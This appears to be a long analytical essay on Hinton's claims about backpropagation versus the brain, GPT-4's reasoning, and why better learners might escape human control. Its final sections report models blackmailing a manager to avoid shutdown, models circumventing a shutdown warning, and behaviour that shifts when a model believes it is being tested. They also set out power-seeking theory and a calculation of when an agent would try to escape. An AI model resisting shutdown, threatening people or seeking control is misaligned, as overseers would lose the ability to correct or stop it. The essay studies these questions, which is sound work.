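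The usual estimate of how much a person remembers, about a billion bits, comes from Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He estimated how fast people take in information they can still remember later and how fast they lose it, rather than counting synapses. Ralph Merkle's summary, *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, puts the rate of intake at about two bits a second, whether people were studying words, pictures, or music.

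Researchers infer the information capacity of synapses from their sizes, since bigger synapses are stronger. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked in rat brain tissue for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size showed how imprecisely the brain sets it. The pairs matched closely enough to allow about 26 distinct sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits.

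| | Model with a trillion weights | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Capacity of each connection | 2 to 4 bits | 1.9 to 4.7 bits |
| Total capacity | 2 to 4 trillion bits | 190 to 470 trillion bits |
| Knowledge held | up to 2 trillion bits | about 1 billion bits |
| Knowledge per connection | up to 2 bits | 0.00001 bits |

On these figures, the model holds up to 2,000 times as much as the person, and 200,000 times as much per connection. Hinton's arithmetic is about right, but his inference from it is much weaker. A connection in a brain can hold roughly as much as one in a model, and the model stores more per connection because it uses nearly all of that capacity while the person uses almost none of it.

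A shortage of information to store is enough to explain why connections in people's brains are empty, without assuming that the brain's learning method is bad. Over a long life of about two billion seconds, a method that stored 1,000 bits per second, 500 times Landauer's rate, would still use only about one per cent of the brain's capacity. Landauer speculated that the large surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.

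The figures for both the brain and the model are also shaky. Landauer counted what people could recall or recognise, but left out what a brain must store to walk or perceive objects. If those skills took up a trillion bits, a person would store about half as much as the model. The model's figure of two bits per weight is a maximum reached under ideal conditions. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on seven parts useless text to one part useful text, with each useful fact appearing 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special label reduced the loss to a factor of two.

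OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, and Allen-Zhu and Li treat the figure of more than a trillion weights as a rumour. Meta did publish the size of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights. At two bits each, those weights could hold 810 times Landauer's figure for a person. With the heavy loss from useless text, they could hold about 20 times his figure. So a model probably stores more facts than a person in fewer connections, but the ratio could be far from the one Hinton gave.

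Counting one synapse as one weight also leaves out much of the brain's complexity. A weight is a fixed number that the network applies to every word it reads, whereas a synapse changes strength from moment to moment, often fails to pass a signal on, and sits on a branch that does some computing of its own. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex.

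### How well the brain-like methods work

A fairer comparison trains the same network on the same data, once with backpropagation and once with a rival algorithm. Hinton made this comparison with his forward-forward algorithm. He wrote a label into the border of each picture of a handwritten digit, using the right label on some copies and a wrong one on others. Each layer computed its "goodness", the sum of the squares of its units' activities, and adjusted its own weights to raise goodness above a threshold for correctly labelled pictures and lower it below the threshold for mislabelled ones. To classify a new picture, Hinton ran the network with each of the ten labels and picked the one that produced the highest goodness.

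On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the method had an error rate of about 1.4 per cent, similar to backpropagation's, but took roughly three times as many passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten categories, it got 59 per cent right, compared with 61 to 63 per cent for backpropagation. Hinton concluded that the method was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was plentiful.

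*Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) repeated the MNIST result. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, then studied 300 training runs on networks of two to 32 layers. The deeper layers improved later than the shallow ones, and the network's overall accuracy followed that of the shallow layers more closely than that of the deeper ones. This is a likely reason the method has trouble with scale. Under backpropagation, an early layer learns whatever helps the layers after it, whereas a forward-forward layer has no information about them. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) write in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* that the method in effect trains a series of networks with one hidden layer each. They consider it less effective than backpropagation, but pursue it because it could save energy. Lv and colleagues likewise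 found it comparable on small problems and worse on large models.

Later versions do better. One by Andreas Papachristodoulou and colleagues, in which groups of units compete to represent each category, reached 78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Good networks trained with backpropagation had passed 95 per cent years earlier.

Predictive coding has come closer to backpropagation. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network first adjusts its activities to make the total mismatch between predictions and activities as small as possible. Each weight then changes in response to the mismatch next to it. In 2024 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues published a set of standard tests and found that a version of predictive coding matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 in a five-layer network, at about 89 per cent accuracy. Adding layers made predictive coding worse, though it normally helps backpropagation.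 In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used predictive coding to train networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple tasks.

NoProp, a different approach introduced in 2025, trains each block of a network separately to remove noise from a guess at the answer. Qinyu Li and colleagues reported about 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which matched backpropagation in their set-up.

| Method | Test | Score | Backpropagation in a similar network |
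|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment (2018) | ImageNet | 7% | 29% |
| Forward-forward (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 59% | 61–63% |
| Predictive coding (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 89% | 89% |
| NoProp (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 80% |

The ties in the table are all on small pictures. Language models are a harder test, and even the successes there depend on backpropagation. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues took language models already trained with backpropagation and adapted them to new tasks using forward passes alone. They changed all the weights at once in a random direction, checked whether the error rose or fell, and often did about as well as backpropagation while using far less memory. Adamson notes that research on large forward-forward models is lacking and that most of the work has been on classifying images.

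One rival method has outperformed backpropagation under conditions more like those an animal faces. In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed that brains use what they call prospective configuration, in which a network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. Predictive coding networks behave this way. In the paper's example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, though it can still smell the fish.

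In a small network where every weight is 1, seeing the river gives a hidden unit an activity of 1, which predicts a smell of 1 and a sound of 1. The actual sound is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers both the weight to the sound and the shared weight from the river to the hidden unit from 1 to 0.9. The predicted sound drops to 0.81, but the predicted smell, which was already correct, also drops to 0.9. Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at two-thirds, a compromise between the three mismatches. The weight to the smell then rises a little to make up for the weaker hidden unit. After one step, the predicted sound is 0.92 and the predicted smell is 0.99. The sound prediction improves more slowly than under backpropagation, but for each unit of improvement, the smell prediction worsens by less than a third as much.

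In simulations with small networks, Song and colleagues found that this method learned better than backpropagation when examples came one at a time, when data was scarce, and when the task kept changing. But the network has to settle before every change, which takes many steps on a digital chip. This evidence suggests that the better method depends on what the learner has to do.

### The words a child hears

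The best-known objection to Hinton's view is that people learn from far less data than language models do. A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 120,000 times as many. If learning well means learning a lot from limited data, the brain appears to be much better at it.

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this gap is due to the method. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, much of it speech to children, simple books, and subtitles. The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel at the University of Oslo. It picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 per cent of the time, while individual people agree with the official answers about 89 per cent of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as where things are and what people can do with them,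 it scored 58 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

So a network trained by backpropagation can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without needing trillions. But the network learned little about the world those words describe. The models also went over the same text many times, which children can't do with the speech they hear. The organisers found that entrants who used more computing generally did better, and from 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

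Children also learn from what they see and touch. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had been trained on by 2024. Much of that visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and children born blind still learn to talk. But sight and touch could explain why a child can predict that a cup will fall when someone lets go of it, while a model trained on 100 million words may not be able to.

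Hinton's other reply to this objection, besides the few-shot learning he mentioned at MIT, is that brains and models are in opposite situations. Models have trillions of examples and must fit what they learn into relatively few connections. People have little experience but "connections to spare", he told Mounk, so the two are "solving somewhat different problems". The figures support this. Llama 3 had about 37 tokens of text for each weight, while a brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 50,000 synapses for each second of a long life.

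This is a reasonable defence of backpropagation, but it undermines much of the packing argument. If the brain's problem is to learn quickly from scarce experience, and it has connections to spare, it has no reason to use them sparingly, so storing very little per connection isn't a sign that it learns badly. Packing a lot into each connection shows that backpropagation is good at the problem the models face, but not that it would do better than the brain at the problem the brain faces.

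In an interview on AIhub, Hinton estimated that a person's eyes fixate up to ten billion times in a lifetime, which leaves 10,000 synapses for each fixation. He used backpropagation to train a network with the same ratio of weights to examples on MNIST's 60,000 digits, which would mean about 600 million weights. He agreed that networks with so many weights do learn, and thought the reason was basically early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the noise in its examples. This suggests that backpropagation can work with the brain's ratio of connections to examples, but not that it learns as much from each example as a brain would.

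### What a failed search can show

Hinton's other argument is that he and others looked for a brain-like method as good as backpropagation and did not find one. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2023 that this does not show that no such method exists. The brain is a reason to think one might, since it learns language from 100 million words and, unlike GPT-BERT, also ends up knowing a good deal about the world.

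Very able researchers, including Hinton, have searched for decades for an alternative that works as well as backpropagation. Their failure to find one is some evidence that backpropagation is better. But almost all the tests used small networks, and engineers have spent years fitting chips and software to backpropagation, which puts alternatives at a disadvantage.

Hinton told Mounk that in 1986 he and his colleagues thought backpropagation had solved the problem of learning. In the following years, their networks could read the amounts on cheques but could not recognise real objects in photographs. The networks needed about a million times as much data and computing, but when the researchers suggested that bigger networks might help, people took it for an excuse. Someone who judged backpropagation by its results in 1995 would have dismissed it. The brain-like methods may be in the same position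 now, or they may just be worse, and tests on CIFAR-10 can't settle which.

Huszár's objection weakens Hinton's comparison with the brain more than it weakens the capability claim. If someone discovered how the brain learns so much from so little data, a digital computer could run that method too, though perhaps slowly at first, and identical copies could still pool what they learned. Machines would then have the brain's advantage as well as the ones they already have.

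## What did GPT-4 show Hinton, and has it held up?

Hinton changed his dates for when machines would overtake people because of what he saw when he tried the latest language models. Google's PaLM surprised him first. For years he had said it would be a long time before a machine could explain why a joke was funny, which he treated as a kind of litmus test. Then he made up a joke, and PaLM explained it clearly. "That shocked me", he told Lazarus. He couldn't recall the joke afterwards, but Google's 2022 paper on PaLM has similar ones. In one, Google hires an eloquent whale for its chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that "pod" can mean a group of whales or a group of Google's chips.

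Hinton was making parts of his argument before GPT-4 came out, so Noema gives the model too large a role when it traces his departure from Google to an "epiphany" at its release. In January 2023, two months before the release, he recorded an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. In it he made his point about copies pooling what they learn, and said that ChatGPT understood what it wrote. His example was its account of losing a sock in the dryer, in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT wrote that socks are endowed with inalienable rights "by their manufacturer". Hinton said the model had grasped that a manufacturer is to a sock what God is to a person.

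But in January he also declined to guess more than five years ahead, and he said that chatbots were not so good at explicit reasoning (nor, he added, were people). GPT-4 gave him an example of the kind of reasoning he had found weak in chatbots.

### The paint puzzle

Hinton adapted the puzzle from one suggested by Hector Levesque, a Toronto computer scientist who had spent his career on the rival, logic-based approach to AI. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years, so what should he do?

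Solving the puzzle requires comparing two lengths of time. The yellow rooms will turn white within a year, before the deadline, so only the blue rooms need work. At the EmTech conference in May 2023, Hinton said GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow. He agreed that this was not the natural solution, but it works, and he thought the model could not have found it without understanding what fading is and how long things take.

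That October he tried the puzzle on camera for CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). This time GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone, with the added warnings that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The warning about fading is not obviously right, though, since a good coat of white paint would hide the yellow underneath.

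Hinton was also struck by how much GPT-4 knew about so many subjects. He rated its reasoning lower, guessing at an IQ of perhaps 80 or 90, which would put it above roughly 9 to 25 per cent of people. A single number works tolerably well for people because someone who is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at others, but IQ is an awkward measure for a language model.

GPT-4's abilities were not linked in the same way. OpenAI reported that it scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, though Eric Martínez later argued that a fairer comparison put it below the 69th. Yet *GPT-4 Can’t Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) gives an example of GPT-4 failing a question that any lawyer could answer. Mable had a normal heart rate at 9 a.m. and normal blood pressure at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that there was not enough information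 to tell. Like the paint puzzle, the question requires only comparing times.

### What one puzzle can establish

One correct answer shows that GPT-4 could solve the puzzle, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would solve similar ones. The usual statistical standard rules out a success rate only if that rate would make the result less than 5 per cent likely, so one correct answer rules out only rates below 5 per cent. Solving 20 different puzzles in a row would have ruled out any rate below about 86 per cent.

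In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Gary Marcus complained that the CBS broadcast showed viewers a success and none of the failures, such as a chatbot's claim that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton about neural networks for 30 years. But a list of failures is also selective, and it shows that a model is unreliable, not that it lacks the ability altogether. Counting both successes and failures is more informative. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests of GPT-4's predecessor.

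GPT-4 probably did not copy its answer, because its training text mostly ended in September 2021, well before Hinton made the puzzle public, and few people would have written advice to paint blue rooms yellow. It could still have adapted a standard answer to similar puzzles. Changing a detail that alters the correct answer would test this. If the owner wanted white rooms in six months, for example, the yellow ones might not fade in time. A model that was adapting a standard answer would still give an answer that left the yellow rooms unpainted.

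Researchers ran many tests of this sort in 2023 and 2024. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so that 27 + 62 = 100. It was nearly perfect at ordinary addition but far worse in base 9. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often could not name Cruise when asked for her son.

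Irrelevant details also caused errors. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Distractions of this kind cut the worst-affected model's accuracy by 65 per cent. Marcus saw the same weakness in a study where reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed the ranking of models. He argued in *Further Trouble in Hinton City* that a system with deep understanding would not be so easily disrupted.

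Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on the video game Baba Is You, in which the rules are words on tiles that the player can push around. Breaking up the row "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls, and lining up "door is win" makes the door the goal. All three models failed badly when a level required them to change and combine rules in new ways.

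One result from the same period favoured Hinton. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school maths problems to match a well-known published set. Several smaller models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, but GPT-4 did about equally well on both. So GPT-4 could reason about problems it had not seen, but it relied on a familiar form much more than the CBS demonstration suggested.

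Hinton himself got a wrong answer from GPT-4 in May 2025, when he asked it how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. GPT-4 said two, but the answer is one, because Sally is one of the two sisters. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot more* (2025) reports that he admitted trusting the model more than he should.

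### The dispute over understanding

Hinton had a more general argument that GPT-4 understood. "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately", he told CBS News. He told Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker* that a writer's choice of the next word draws on more or less everything the writer has ever learned. In the paint puzzle, for example, whether the next word after "the yellow rooms" should be "need" or "don't" depends on how fast the paint fades and when the deadline is, so a model that ignored either would often predict the wrong word.

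Marcus calls this inference false. He argues that a program with a large enough database could do a half-decent job by finding the most similar sentence and repeating what came next, much as he could answer in ancient Greek without understanding any. Literal lookup would soon fail, because there are too many possible passages to store. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ possible 20-word passages, ten million times the number of words in a ten-trillion-word training text. Marcus accepts that language models do more than look things up, but argues that they might still predict well from shallow patterns, without any model of what the words are about.

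Two experiments on small networks give some evidence on this. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the activity of the network's units. When they altered that activity to move a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. The network had built a model of the board, which was never in its training data, purely because the model helped it predict moves.

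Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The best network gave valid directions almost every time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist. Closing one per cent of the real streets cut its accuracy to 67 per cent. Learning to predict can therefore produce either an accurate model of the world or an incoherent one that works until something changes, and good predictions alone don't show which a network has learned.

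Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made a more basic objection in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. The text seems meaningful, they argued, because people are used to inferring a speaker's intentions, and they do the same with a machine that has none. Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them well enough for small talk. When a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

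Chatbots now give usable advice about bears, so a system trained on enough text can be useful in the situation Bender and Koller chose, whether or not its words mean anything to it. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who could reply that the models were trained on what thousands of people with experience of bears have written.

Yann LeCun objects that text contains too little information about the world. He and philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. In January 2022, he had told podcaster Lex Fridman that when someone pushes a table, the things on it move too, and that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger language model wouldn't learn it. A year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. LeCun had underestimated how much people write about the physical world, or how much a model can infer from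 what they write.

Hinton replied to the claim that understanding requires action in a *New Statesman* interview, which the economist Tyler Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*. "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists", he said. "They can't act on black holes." His example shows that one can understand a thing without acting on it. But astrophysicists may have got the idea of gravity that they apply to black holes from a lifetime of dropping, throwing and lifting things, which a language model has never done.

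Hinton's and LeCun's views are closer than the joke suggests. Hinton told WNYC Studios that machines could in principle think without senses, but that in practice it is much easier to build an intelligent system that has them. In an October 2023 talk, covered in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said networks could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world. LeCun thinks there is not much understanding without such action. The German neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg still sided with LeCun in September 2026, arguing in hpd's *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* that machines cannot become truly autonomous without roots in a real and social environment.

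Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Hinton told the *New Statesman* that it is not "some kind of magic internal essence" but an updating of what a system knows, and he denied that people have an inner theatre where thoughts appear. Cowen thinks there is an inner theatre of some kind. He also points out that Hinton's warning doesn't need this theory, since a machine could be dangerous even if its mind were nothing like a human one. Hinton's claim about the models' capability doesn't need it either, just as a chess program beats grandmasters whether or not anyone agrees that it understands chess. His argument depends on whether the models can handle problems unlike those in their training, and researchers can test that without settling what understanding is.

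### Where things stood at the end of 2026

In *My Bet*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander described a cycle in AI criticism. A critic finds a task that the newest model fails and says it requires true intelligence. A few months or years later a bigger model does it, and the critic finds a slightly harder task. Since then, events have mostly gone as he expected. However, success on a published example is weak evidence, because the next model's training data may include the example and its answer.

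Unsolved mathematical problems avoid this difficulty, because a model can't repeat a solution from its training text if nobody has written one. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of that space in place. One of the company's internal models found a counterexample, and proof-checking software verified a formal version, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month.

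Exam scores have also risen quickly. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. In software, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

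The models still fail often. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems and in October 2026 posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten, though it usually got only one prompt per problem. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that someone can check and open-ended ones. There is no answer key for deciding which problem is worth solving, or whether a hospital should change how it treats its patients. LeCun's objection remains strongest where models still learn less than people do from a few days in a new job and robots are still clumsy with unfamiliar objects.

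Hinton himself has mistaken success at a task for success at a job. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because networks were getting good at reading scans. Seven years later, Marcus noted that machines had not replaced any radiologists. Radiologists also read case notes and weigh a patient's history, and a good score on images is weak evidence of how well a machine would do those things.

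### Why the models improved

Hinton told CBS News in October 2023 that in five years systems like GPT-4 might well reason better than people. In mathematics, they did so in about three. An IQ of 80 or 90 would clearly be too low an estimate for the best models of 2026, and although their performance is still uneven, that doesn't change the direction of progress. This is strong support for his forecast that machines would soon rival people. He now thinks even his later dates were too cautious. He told the American broadcaster PBS in November 2026 that he had expected superintelligence to take 10 or 20 years, but people inside the big companies had since told him they feared it could come within the next few (interview carried in Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多*, 2026).

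However, the forecast could be right for reasons other than the ones Hinton gave. In 2023 he said the models were capable because they learned by backpropagation and because copies of a model could pool their experience. But much of the later improvement in reasoning came from training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and from letting them write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

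In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear comparison of a language model before and after further training. Its researchers took a model already trained to predict text, gave it problems in mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct answers. The model's score on the AIME, a contest for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, though the network had no more weights than before. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each question 64 times and the researchers used the most common answer.

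This second gain involved no learning, because the weights stayed the same. The first did involve learning, but only a little from each attempt, because a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, however many pages of reasoning came before it. This is very different from the efficient packing of knowledge that impressed Hinton.

His explanation still covers part of the gain. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation to work out how to change the weights, and companies run many copies of a model at once and pool the results of their attempts. Reinforcement learning may also depend heavily on what the model learned from text. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better on a single try after reinforcement learning, but with hundreds of tries the original models solved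 at least as many problems. A model that gets a problem right 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 100 tries. In these tests, reinforcement learning seemed mostly to make models more likely to produce good solutions that they could already produce occasionally.

No one has compared either the old methods or the new ones with a brain given the same amount of experience. The models that now prove theorems have read far more text and worked through far more practice problems than any mathematician could in a lifetime. Their success shows that machines with that much experience can surpass experts, which is enough to support the forecast. It doesn't show whether they would still be ahead of a mathematician who had as much experience.

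## Why would better learners escape human control?

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, yet nobody expects it to stop its owners from switching it off. Its training rewarded it only for winning games, and no move on the board affects its power supply. So a machine can far outdo people at a task without any motive to escape their control. This is an example of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Even if Hinton is right that digital networks learn better than brains, that doesn't establish what they would try to do.

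Hinton accepts that AI lacks the inherent motivations people have, such as finding food and staying alive, as he said at EmTech in the talk that Brown covered. To get from better learning to a loss of control, he adds four premises. First, systems that can set their own subgoals will find that more control helps them achieve most goals. Second, they will have learned how to manipulate people from what people have written. Third, competition will favour the systems that seek power. Fourth, less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.

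### From subgoals to control

Hinton explained subgoals to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, with the example of a trip to America, which starts with getting to an airport. He expects a clever enough AI agent (a system that can act for its user) to find two subgoals that help with nearly every task. One is to stay in existence, and the other, he told Rothman (2023) in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, is to "get more control". Nobody has to program either of them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and other writers had set it out well before 2023.

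Yann LeCun thinks this kind of worry is misplaced. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social primates, and that intelligence alone produces no such drive. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious by nature, but Hinton argues that an agent would seek control because control helps it achieve its other goals.

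The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar reply to LeCun in an online debate that year, saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. LeCun answered that the robot loses this reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers can outweigh it by adding safeguards to the robot's objective. Their disagreement then depends on whether people can give machines the objectives they intend.

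LeCun presented a design for this at Harvard in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). The system would predict the results of possible plans, score them against an objective that people set, and choose only among plans that respect its guardrails. The Decoder lists some of these guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In slides reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun also predicts that machines will eventually overtake people in every domain.

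Language models, by contrast, acquire their aims through training, which sometimes instils the wrong ones. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives examples from simple systems. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. LeCun's design would avoid some of these errors, but only where designers can state precisely what they want. Engineers can measure the distance between a knife and a person, but nobody yet knows how to measure subservience or empathy well enough for a machine to calculate with them.

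### Does power-seeking follow from having goals?

Thorstad thinks such errors are too small to support Hinton's conclusion. Power would help an agent reach many goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

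Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues counted outcomes. Suppose an agent can accept a shutdown, which is one outcome, or stay on, which leads to any of nine others. If its preferences are random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers to stay on in 90 per cent of cases. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping more options open.

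Thorstad replies with a trick he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown outcome with 91 harmless ones that an agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same reasoning, 91 per cent of agents would prefer to go in and stay there. A sensible agent would see that these outcomes are much alike, but then the number of outcomes on each side is weak evidence of whether it would resist a shutdown. Real preferences aren't random either, since engineers train systems towards some and away from others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, accepts random preferences for the sake of argument and still finds only biases towards keeping options open, not guarantees.

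In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He agrees that it often predicts little, because there is no single scale of power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants the power to rule out the few bad ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to bring about the few good ones. But near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything, would suit both.

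A simplified calculation shows when an agent would try to escape human control. The agent's worst outcome is scored as 0 and its best as 1. If success is worth nearly 1, failure is worth 0, and the chance of success is *p*, then trying is worth about *p*. The agent is better off trying only if *p* is greater than *q*, the value of leaving things alone. An agent content with the way things are, with *q* at 0.9, would need about a 90 per cent chance of success, while one with *q* at 0.2 would need only about 20 per cent. In a world where many powerful parties limit what any one of them can do, *p* is low and most agents would do better not to try.

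Better learning raises *p* without giving a machine any new motive, so goals that were harmless in a weak system could be dangerous in a strong one. The calculation also shows two ways to reduce the danger besides keeping machines weak. People can give machines goals that ordinary life satisfies well, or train them to avoid seizing power, as most people do, no matter what they would gain.

Thorstad has some hope for such training. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise what people would object to, but not that it would avoid doing those things when carrying out a task.

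### What models did in tests

The best-known test of how models act comes from Anthropic. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs, and models from four other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid shutdown or protect their task.

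Hinton told Zhao that this was self-preservation developing as a subgoal. Anthropic instead traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, the model was imitating a familiar story more than working out what would serve its goal. Imitation should fade if engineers change the training, whereas a subgoal that follows from having a task should keep coming back.

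*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that followed. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Some of the new training used conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, so the models didn't just memorise the right answer to the blackmail scenario. But they may have learned to recognise it as a test. In the original experiment, Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

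In a second experiment, on shutdown alone, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and carried on in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

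Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. He also cites a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, in which the resistance disappeared when they told three models exactly how to comply, and also when they said the models would be wiped and replaced by a better system. An agent intent on survival should have resisted more when told it would be wiped. The models seem to have been confused about which instruction took priority.

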